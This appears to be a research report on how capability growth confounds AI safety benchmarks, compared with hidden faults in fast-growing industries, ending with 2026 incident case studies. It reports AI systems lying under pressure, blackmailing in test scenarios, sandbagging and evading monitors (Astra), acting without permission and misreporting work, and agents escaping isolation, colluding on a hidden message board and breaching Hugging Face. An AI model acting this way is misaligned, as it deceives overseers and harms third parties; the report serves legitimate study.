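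A high correlation makes the score poor evidence of safety research, but the safety property can still be important and its improvement real. Users benefit if larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, for example. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve. They also warn that overall risk can rise while many safety scores improve, because the same models contain more knowledge about weapons.

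### Later tests with more and newer models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and partly confirmed this. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability rankings than to one another. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, was more closely related to results on reasoning tests than to results on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

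They also found a problem that Ren and colleagues' method can't detect. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often rank models differently, so a model's safety isn't a single quantity. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer can therefore raise a model's refusal score just by making it more cautious, without greater capability or better safety methods.

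*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from R-Judge, a test in which models label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets a headline score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Their other results show how unstable these correlations can be. Among 21 models, those that scored higher on two question-answering benchmarks of knowledge blackmailed and leaked secrets more often in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour. In an extended sample of 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, though the data were consistent with both no change and a substantial one. An apparent trade-off between two agent-safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared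 among 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues' 26 models are a better basis than seven, but their weaker correlations deserve similar caution.

On several newer benchmarks, safety had almost no relationship to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well models apply human rights to particular people's circumstances. On this test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. Comparing models from the same company removes some, but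 not all, of the differences in method.

### How to isolate safety-specific progress

One way to remove the effect of capability is to predict a model's safety score from its capability and measure how far the actual score is from the prediction. Suppose a developer's old model scores 140 on a capability index and 60 on a safety test, and its new model scores 155 and 67. The safety-specific part of the seven-point gain depends on how safety scores usually change with capability.

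| Usual change in safety score per capability point | Expected change from 15 capability points | Safety-specific change |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | +6 | +1 |
| 0 | 0 | +7 |
| −0.4 | −6 | +13 |

If the test resembles TruthfulQA, the first row applies and the developer has achieved very little. If it resembles the sycophancy test, the last row applies, and even an unchanged score of 60 would represent six points of safety progress, because the new model was expected to score worse. Capability growth can therefore make safety research look more or less successful than it is.

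The usual rate of change is hard to measure because companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety research. Compute and software progress are hard to separate for much the same reason. If capability alone adds 0.2 points and the companies' safety work adds the other 0.2, the first row's calculation subtracts three points of real safety progress, and the correct figure is four instead of one.

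Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability in a similar way, using ranks. Models that carried out fewer harmful tasks as agents than their capability predicted also tended to resist jailbreaks better than predicted. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97. So the two tests measure something besides knowledge. But both measure willingness to help with harm, and the result may not extend to other kinds of safety.

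Wang and colleagues compared models of similar capability from different developers. After they adjusted for knowledge, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation on the blackmail test and more than half on the jailbreak test. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. This suggests that developers' choices matter a lot, but the researchers had only a few models from each company, and the two benchmarks they used to adjust for knowledge don't measure skill as an agent.

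*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that better scores on a knowledge test went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). To compare each model with itself across languages, the researchers then removed each model's and each language's average, and the correlation shrank to −0.03. A model that was unusually good at one language was no harder to attack in that language.

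The cleanest way to separate safety gains from capability gains is to keep the model fixed and change only the safety method. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) did this on a small scale. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and by 8.8 for Llama 2 13B. Neither model had become more capable, so the whole gain came from the safety method.

### Honesty and resistance to attack

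*The MASK Benchmark* also provides some of the best evidence on honesty and scale, because it separates honesty from accuracy. Researchers pressure a model to lie about a fact, for example by asking it to write a misleading press statement. Then they ask it neutrally about the same fact several times to establish what it believes. They count its answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief, and a sincere mistake as only inaccurate.

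Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). GPT-4.5 was probably trained with much more compute than GPT-4o but lied almost as often, in 43.5% of cases compared with 44.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6%.

Part of the negative correlation may come from how the benchmark counts lies. A model with no consistent belief can't contradict one, so its answer doesn't count as a lie. Suppose a small model has a belief about half of the questions and lies on half of those, so it lies on 25% of all questions. A large model has a belief about 90% and lies on 40% of those, so it lies on 36%. The large model gets the worse honesty score although it lies less often when it has a belief. Even so, the results don't support the hope that scale makes models honest.

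Studies of jailbreaks and similar attacks find that scale helps somewhat, but not reliably. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models without special safety training were sometimes harder to attack and sometimes not. With adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of attacks, larger models learned from fewer examples. At the sizes studied, attacks would still succeed more often if attacker and defender both doubled their compute. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

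*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much compute an attacker needs, using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Attacks on larger models took more compute, but the models' resistance to jailbreaks did not increase as much, and the benefit of size depended on the type of attack. The extra compute deters an attacker with little money, but it is less of an obstacle to one whose own compute is growing.

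### Longer reasoning and inconsistent errors

Scaling up inference compute raises a different problem, which is that models may do worse on some tasks when they reason for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for such tasks. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so the researchers designed five tasks to provoke the failure and added 15 safety-related tasks from earlier work. They counted a decline only if the confidence intervals did not overlap and either accuracy fell by more than two percentage points or a comparable measure of error rose.

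Scores declined with longer reasoning on some combinations of task and model. The researchers chose the tasks to produce this effect, so the results show that it can happen but not how often users would encounter it. Tasks on which larger models are known to do worse showed little decline with longer reasoning, so the failures caused by bigger training runs seem to differ from those caused by longer reasoning. A developer that tests only one kind of scaling could miss problems caused by the other.

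Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how models fail as well as how often. If a model gets the same question many times and always picks the same wrong answer, its error is systematic. If it picks different wrong answers, its error is inconsistent. The researchers separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

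Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, and variance is the inconsistent part. The researchers defined incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 (every mistake is systematic) to 1 (every mistake is inconsistent). They generally sampled at least 30 answers to each question, on tests of science, general knowledge, programming and safety.

On every task, mistakes were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, but even among answers to the same question, mistakes were much less consistent in the longer ones, though the longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Model size had a mixed effect. Within the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer mistakes at every difficulty level. Their mistakes became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent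 on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

Greater incoherence doesn't mean that a model is less safe overall. If error falls from 0.40 to 0.20 while incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, variance falls from 0.20 to 0.15 and squared bias from 0.20 to 0.05. The larger model has less of both kinds of error, but variance makes up a larger share of what remains. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would be partly reassuring, but most of their evidence comes from questions with known answers, and a model that consistently picks a wrong answer in a science test isn't pursuing a goal. Their results don't rule out a capable model that consistently pursues a goal its developers never intended.

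### OpenAI's Astra models

In OpenAI's tests, some safety measures improved and others worsened between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was much harder to jailbreak than Sol and better at staying within what users had authorised. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also handled harmful requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones.

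Some of this improvement probably came from safety-specific work. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the resistance to jailbreaks, which hasn't reliably improved with capability in other studies. Both kinds of refusal also improved, which suggests more than extra caution, since caution alone would have increased unnecessary refusals.

But Astra became harder to monitor. OpenAI checks its models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits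 "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, and the company's chief scientist, who is "deeply worried" by the trend.

Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. Suppose Sol and Astra each misbehave seriously in 100 tasks, and a monitor that relies partly on their reasoning catches 80 cases for Sol but only 40 for Astra. Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. OpenAI's other tests also found better behaviour, and a monitor can see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. Lower monitorability therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference in flags, but an outsider can't tell how much it explains.

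The comparison between Sol and Astra can't measure the effect of compute on safety either, because OpenAI changed the mix of pretraining data, the grading of answers in reinforcement learning and the training against jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) reports that it also changed the architecture to looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. If a new architecture made reasoning harder to read, the same compute spent on the old design might not have had that effect.

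The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more capable but less well-behaved than its predecessor. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says it was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, but more likely to continue without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more deceptive and in some tests misreported what it had done. OpenAI shelved the planned October release and has published few of the numbers behind these descriptions.

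The two changes may have a common cause. Training that rewards a model for overcoming obstacles can also teach it to treat a missing permission as an obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that balancing persistence against staying within limits remains difficult. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI seems to think it can fix the problem without repeating pretraining, but the investigation might show that it can't.

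### Using capable models for safety research

More capable models can also produce real safety progress if developers use them for safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that developed new training methods and data to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general capability. An earlier project, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), used a similar agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help.

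Anthropic says its model Claude found methods that improved the results for all ten failures without reducing capability. On deception, Claude's best method closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. If the tested model had originally been honest in 60% of tests, Claude's method would have raised that to 94%, and the human researchers' to 68%. Claude repeatedly tested and revised its ideas, so part of its lead may come from the number of attempts.

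These gains count as safety-specific because the researchers improved safety without relying on a more capable model. They also show how a developer could use inference compute to do safety research, as it already does for other research. The best methods also worked on safety benchmarks that the agents had not seen, on models more than four times as large, and under Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations with a hostile user. These checks make it less likely that the agents trained the models for the tests, which is the usual objection to such results.

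The approach depends on a test that can detect the failure. Automated researchers can work on deception because benchmarks can measure some forms of it. But if a model can underperform in an evaluation without anyone noticing, as Astra did when testers instructed it to, the automated researchers could optimise a score that no longer reflects how the model behaves.

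## How fast growth hides problems in other industries

AI developers have been growing fast for only a few years, so much of the evidence on growth and hidden faults comes from older industries such as banking, car making and aviation. In those industries, growth has concealed faults in three ways. First, harm can appear long after the activity that caused it, so a company whose business is mostly new looks healthier than it is. Second, rising revenue can remove the pressure to fix faults. Third, a company can add staff and tasks faster than it gains experience and builds oversight.

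### Losses that arrive late

Suppose a lender makes 100 three-year loans a year, and 6% of borrowers fail to repay, always in the third year. At any time, 6 of the 300 loans on its books are bad, or 2%. The lender then starts doubling its lending every year by accepting weaker borrowers, and the share who fail to repay rises from 6% to 12%.

| Invented case | Loans in first, second and third year | Failure rate | Bad loans | Share of all loans |
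|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady lending | 100, 100, 100 | 6% | 6 | 2.0% |
| Lending doubles yearly, same borrowers | 400, 200, 100 | 6% | 6 | 0.9% |
| Lending doubles yearly, weaker borrowers | 400, 200, 100 | 12% | 12 | 1.7% |
| One year after growth stops | 400, 400, 200 | 12% | 24 | 2.4% |
| Two years after growth stops | 400, 400, 400 | 12% | 48 | 4.0% |

The loans have become twice as likely to fail, but the share of bad loans has fallen from 2% to 1.7%. The share reaches 4% only after growth stops, and managers may well then blame a recent event for the results of a decision they made years earlier.

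If lending grows by a factor *g* each year and a fraction *f* of each cohort fails, the share of bad loans is

$$\frac{f}{1+g+g^2}$$

The divisor is 3 when lending is steady and 7 when it doubles every year, so the failure rate could rise from 6% to 14% before the share passed 2% again. The effect is much weaker at ordinary growth rates. At 18% a year, the failure rate could rise only to about 7.1%.

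The lender could find the problem by dividing each cohort's failures by the number of loans in that cohort, which here gives 12 out of 100. But even this comparison comes late, because by the time the first weak cohort reaches its third year, the lender has made another 600 loans to the same kind of borrower.

Banking Exchange's *Auto credit among growing risks, says OCC* describes this effect in US car lending. Lenders were accepting weaker borrowers and lending more against each car, and 60-day delinquencies had risen 8.6% in the year to the third quarter of 2014. Benhart, an official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said that fast growth in lending, together with low payments, had obscured delinquency and loss rates as a percentage of total volume.

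Supervisors therefore also look for earlier warnings. The OCC's *Loan Portfolio Management*, a 1998 handbook that the agency replaced in 2026, warned, based on the credit problems of the 1980s, that delinquency rates rise too late for banks to correct a general increase in risk. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, built a Growth Monitoring System that helped it choose banks for extra attention. A sample examiner's comment in Utah Banker (2018) describes a bank where only 1.2% of loans are overdue or no longer accruing interest. The examiner still considers the bank riskier than before, partly because lending has grown about 18% a year and much of the portfolio is "unseasoned", which Utah Banker defines as less than three years old.

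Lenders can also prolong the delay. The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2026) warns that private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, increasingly restructure loans or let borrowers add unpaid interest to their debt, and that this may mask worsening credit. If the invented lender did the same, its weak loans would fail later, and even comparing loans by cohort would not reveal the problem for a while.

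### Revenue and investment that remove the pressure

Growth can also cover the cost of a worsening fault. Suppose a shop's profit would be 20% of sales without mistakes such as lost parcels, but mistakes cost it 5% of sales. On sales of $100 million, it makes a profit of $15 million. If sales double and the cost of mistakes rises to 10% of sales, profit still increases to $20 million. Without the growth, the same rise would have cut profit to $10 million, and somebody would probably have looked for the cause.

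Investors' money can have the same effect in an unprofitable company. In the late 1990s, many online businesses kept prices low and spent heavily on marketing, hoping that growing large early would give them a lasting advantage. In *Limits to growth on the new economy*, Giese and Oliva observed that investors valued the leading company in each category, such as Amazon in books, well above its competitors. Such a company had much more reason to spend money on finding customers than on its warehouse.

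Oliva, Sterman and Giese (2003), in *Limits to Growth in the New Economy*, argue that dot-com companies collapsed after early 2000 partly because many had grown too fast to fill orders or provide good service, not only because a speculative bubble ended. They describe two opposing feedback loops. Growth brings advantages of size, which attract more customers, but it also brings in orders faster than a company can build the capacity to handle them, so service gets worse and customers leave.

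The faster a company grows, the further its trained staff can fall behind its orders. If new staff need three months to become useful, a company that hires for today's orders always has the capacity it needed three months ago. If orders grow 2% a month, that is 94% of what it needs now. At 10% a month it is only 75%, so staff have to delay a quarter of the orders or rush all of them. Total sales can still keep rising, as long as marketing brings in more customers than the company loses to bad service.

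Oliva and Sterman suggest in *Cutting corners and working overtime* (2001) that services are especially prone to this decline because quality is hard to measure and depends on people's time. An employee who spends less time with each customer looks more productive. A US index of customer satisfaction with services fell nine points between 1994 and 1997, which fits their hypothesis but could have many other causes.

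### Postponed improvement work

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain why managers can neglect maintenance and still see good results for months. They did more than a dozen case studies in industries from oil to telecommunications, and built a model in which output depends on hours worked and the capability of the process. Capability builds up slowly through maintenance, training and improvement, and wears away without them.

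For example, suppose an employee spends 32 hours a week on production and eight on improvement, which is just enough to stop the process getting worse. At ten units an hour, the employee makes 320 units a week. If a manager moves all 40 hours to production, output rises to 400. But if capability then falls by 3% a month, output drops below 320 in the eighth month and reaches 278 after a year. By then the employee is too far behind to resume the improvement work, so capability keeps falling. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

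Managers often draw the wrong lesson from the early gain. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, managers demand more output and get the equivalent of six extra hours of work per person each week. Two come from shorter breaks and less wasted time, and four from skipped training and maintenance. Managers cannot see where the hours came from, so they credit all six to harder work and apply more pressure the next time output falls. Staff also conceal problems. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped someone else's defect would be discovered first.

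Repenning and Sterman assume that most organisations are reluctant to hire. But if the company in the example increases its staff by about 3% a month, or 44% a year, total output stays at its new high level while output per person falls. Managers who watch only total output won't notice the decline until hiring stops.

### Toyota and ValuJet

Experience is the one input a growing company can't speed up much. If a workforce grows 20% a year and nobody leaves, 58% of the staff have been there at least three years. If it doubles every year, only 12.5% have.

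Toyota's president blamed this kind of gap for the company's safety crisis. Toyota became the world's largest carmaker in 2008. By February 2010 it was recalling 8.5 million cars, according to WBUR's *Toyota CEO Apologizes For Recall, Accidents* (2010). *'I Am Deeply Sorry,' Toyota Chief Tells US Congress* reports that people had linked at least 39 deaths to defects in its cars.

Toyoda (2010), in *Prepared Testimony of Akio Toyoda*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Toyota had grown faster than it could develop its people and its organisation. He said the company's traditional priorities of safety first, then quality, then volume "became confused". Staff were less able to stop and make improvements, and the company listened less to customers. A single division in Japan decided all recalls. Toyoda promised to give each region a say in those decisions, appoint a product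 safety executive and bring in outside experts on quality.

His testimony shows how the company's leader explained the failures, but it is weak evidence that growth caused them. He did not trace any particular defect to the pace of expansion or compare Toyota with carmakers that grew more slowly. He had taken office only the previous June, so the growth he criticised had mostly happened under his predecessors. A company that sells more cars will also have larger recalls even if its defect rate stays the same.

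The crash of ValuJet Flight 592 is a useful example because independent investigators examined it. ValuJet was a low-cost US airline that grew from two aircraft to 52 in less than three years, according to Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592*. On 11 May 1996, one of its aircraft caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades. The US accident investigators' summary, NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact With Terrain Valujet Airlines Flight 592 DC-9-32, N904VJ*, records that all 105 passengers and five crew died.

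The fire began with expired chemical oxygen generators, which produce heat as well as oxygen. The maintenance contractor SabreTech had removed them from ValuJet aircraft, and they went into the cargo hold in cardboard boxes, next to tyres. According to BTW Media, the NTSB's finding of probable cause included three failures: SabreTech did not package and identify the generators properly, ValuJet did not oversee its contractor properly, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had not required smoke detection and fire suppression in such holds. Aerossurance reproduces the contributing factors, which include the FAA's inadequate response to earlier generator fires and ValuJet's failure to ensure that staff were trained in hazardous materials and knew the airline did not carry them. The NTSB also examined the FAA's oversight of the airline and its maintenance contractors,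 according to accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*.

Growth is not one of the three probable causes. An old, slow-growing airline could have had the same unprotected hold, because no rule required protection. But ValuJet's poor oversight of a contractor is the kind of failure you would expect when an airline adds aircraft faster than experienced supervisors.

The regulator had also fallen behind. Three days after the crash, FAA administrator David Hinson told a Senate committee, "When we say an airline is safe to fly, it is safe to fly," as FlightGlobal reported. By June he had admitted to Congress that the FAA had reacted too slowly to safety problems it had already found at ValuJet, and that the airline's "extraordinarily rapid growth" had created problems. Both the airline and the regulator knew of some problems before the crash, so growth had not hidden everything. In April,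 ValuJet had promised to slow its expansion to improve flight operations and maintenance.

### Less money can also mean less safety

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found that more profitable airlines tended to have fewer accidents, roughly the opposite of what we would expect if revenue made companies careless. She studied 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986 and related each year's accidents to the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses. After adjusting for flight length, the airline's experience, international routes and changes over time, she found that a margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

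That estimate was only marginally significant, but the effect was larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This makes the result hard to explain by some airlines having managers who are better at both profit and safety. The link was strongest for small airlines, and she found no clear effect for the largest ones, perhaps because they could raise money more easily or the FAA watched them more closely.

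Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident. Among small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents. Experience seemed to matter too, since an additional 2.5 billion miles flown was associated with 63% fewer reports. This fits the idea that growth can outpace experience. However, Rose found no clear effect of experience on total accidents, and airlines differ in how much they report.

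Accidents are so rare that managers can learn little from their own airline's accident record. At the average rate of about three accidents per million departures, an airline with 150,000 flights a year would have one roughly every two years. If its risk doubled, it would have about a 40% chance of having no accidents in a given year.

A later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. One explanation is that managers who are close to a target are tempted to spend less on safety to reach it. If so, a company with plenty of money can still be at risk when its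 targets rise as fast as its revenue.

Neither study measured growth, and an airline can grow while losing money or earn a good profit without growing. The studies' results are evidence against the idea that money generally makes companies careless, but they don't show that fast growth is safe.

The loss of NASA's space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows that faults can also stay hidden in an organisation with a shrinking budget. Foam insulation struck the wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing its seven astronauts. Foam had come off on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, so managers had grown used to it. The investigation board listed years of limited resources and schedule pressure among the organisational causes of the accident.

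### When growth pays for repairs

The capability trap can also start with budget cuts. Repenning and Sterman describe how chemical companies cut costs after the 1973 oil crisis. Plants had to repair broken equipment at once, so they cut planned maintenance instead. This led to more breakdowns, which left even less time for planned work. By 1991, Du Pont was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, but its equipment was running 10–15% less of the time.

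Du Pont taught its staff about the trap with a game that simulated a plant. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% in the plants that adopted the programme and rose 7% in 23 comparable plants that did not. The company does not seem to have chosen the plants at random, so those with keener managers may have joined first.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Its maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58. The refinery made this improvement while BP was trying to sell it and then planning to close it. One repair cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Members of the team had known how to do it for eight years but had believed there was no time for improvement.

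Growth can provide that time. In the earlier example, an employee stopped all improvement work to produce 400 units a week instead of 320. A company that hires 25% more people can give everyone back their eight hours for improvement work without reducing its total output. A company that isn't growing would have to accept lower output or higher costs first, as the Lima refinery did.

The extra staff help only if managers reserve staff time for repairs. In the successful programmes that Repenning and Sterman studied, leaders often put the resources freed by improvements into further improvement. In other programmes, higher targets or staff cuts soon absorbed those resources. If every new employee works on meeting new demand, growth adds work without adding time for repairs.

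Growth is therefore most likely to fund repairs when a fault soon causes visible harm and managers assign people and money to fixing it. It is most likely to hide a fault when the harm comes late, managers watch only totals or averages, and every new hire works on further expansion. Slowing down helps with future work but does not undo past mistakes. The invented lender's share of bad loans peaks two years after it stops growing, and ValuJet Flight 592 crashed the month after the airline committed to slowing its expansion.

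## Case reports from AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are growing fast enough to run into the problems that older industries had. In unaudited figures, Anthropic reported that its annualised revenue (recent monthly sales multiplied by twelve) rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August, and OpenAI reported recurring revenue of $10 billion a year in June 2025, up from roughly $5.5 billion six months earlier. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California's AI industry had attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to these two companies. The leading developers were doubling or tripling their staff each year up to 2025.

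Both companies disclosed serious safety failures in 2026. Growth may have hidden these faults, because good results gave nobody a reason to look. It may have caused them, because the work expanded faster than the checks on it. Or the companies may simply have become better at finding faults that they had always had. A count of incidents can't distinguish between these explanations, because it depends on three things:

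$$\text{reported incidents} = r \times U \times m$$

Here *r* is the rate of incidents per task, *U* is the number of tasks and *m* is the share of incidents that the developer detects. Suppose a developer's agents cause one incident per million tasks. In the first year they do 40 million tasks and the developer detects a quarter of the incidents, so it reports 10. In the second year the agents cause incidents at the same rate, but they do 80 million tasks and the developer detects every incident, so it reports 80.

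### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups.

Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. A few days later Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Altman and Greg Brockman defended the company's safety record in a longer statement. Neither reply gave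 a figure for the compute the team had received.

Growth would have diluted the pledge even if OpenAI had kept it, because the 20% referred to a fixed amount. If a company has 100 units of compute when it makes such a promise, it owes the team 20 units over four years. If its compute triples each year, it has 900 units after two years, and the full 20 units equal about 2% of that.

Leike's account supports the view that growth caused the problem, since products and alignment research competed for the same chips. He is one side in a dispute, but the Fortune report is consistent with his account. The evidence that growth hid the problem is weaker. Vox reported in the same month that people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms, but such agreements can hide problems at a company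 of any size. AP's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general claims the company suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. No court has yet established this.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, which take long series of actions without a person directing each one, and OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. The agents shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised inside one of OpenAI's internal software services.

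OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company had plenty of warning. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May. By late May, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission and one agent use the message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the message board again, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the software service had crashed, investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and the main intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July.

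Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board that OpenAI's responders had identified eight days earlier, a problem that better software would not have fixed.

OpenAI had already built tools that might have prevented the breach. It was monitoring the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. OpenAI ran both checks after the incident, which it had used to improve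 its monitoring, so the results may overstate how well the safeguards would have worked in July.

The tests also encouraged misbehaviour. They included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's later review found that cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. This is evidence that behaviour worsened, and better monitoring alone can't explain the increase if OpenAI used the same monitor throughout the run.

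Independent investigators could check only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR, as they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a short summary of that work that about 1,200 agents used the board and that they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. But Fortune reports in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only. The warnings in May and June fall outside that period, so the evidence about what the company knew beforehand comes mainly from the company itself.

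The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, calls the attack entirely foreseeable and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a company culture that he said put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. In a reply quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI said that it had investigated openly and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem found at every major AI company.

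The two sides also differ on how OpenAI learned of the breach. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have found out from Hugging Face. OpenAI says one of its own alerts started the investigation on 19 July, and an exchange with Hugging Face the next day helped establish the connection. On either account, OpenAI made the connection a week after the main intrusion and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

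The published documents best support the claim that the models' abilities grew faster than the controls around them, which is narrower than California's claim. They contain little evidence that commercial success hid the fault, since several employees had seen signs of it. Better monitoring explains many of the later discoveries. After July, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Most of those cases might never have been found without that review.

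### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the test environments. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

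Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July, the earliest from April. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

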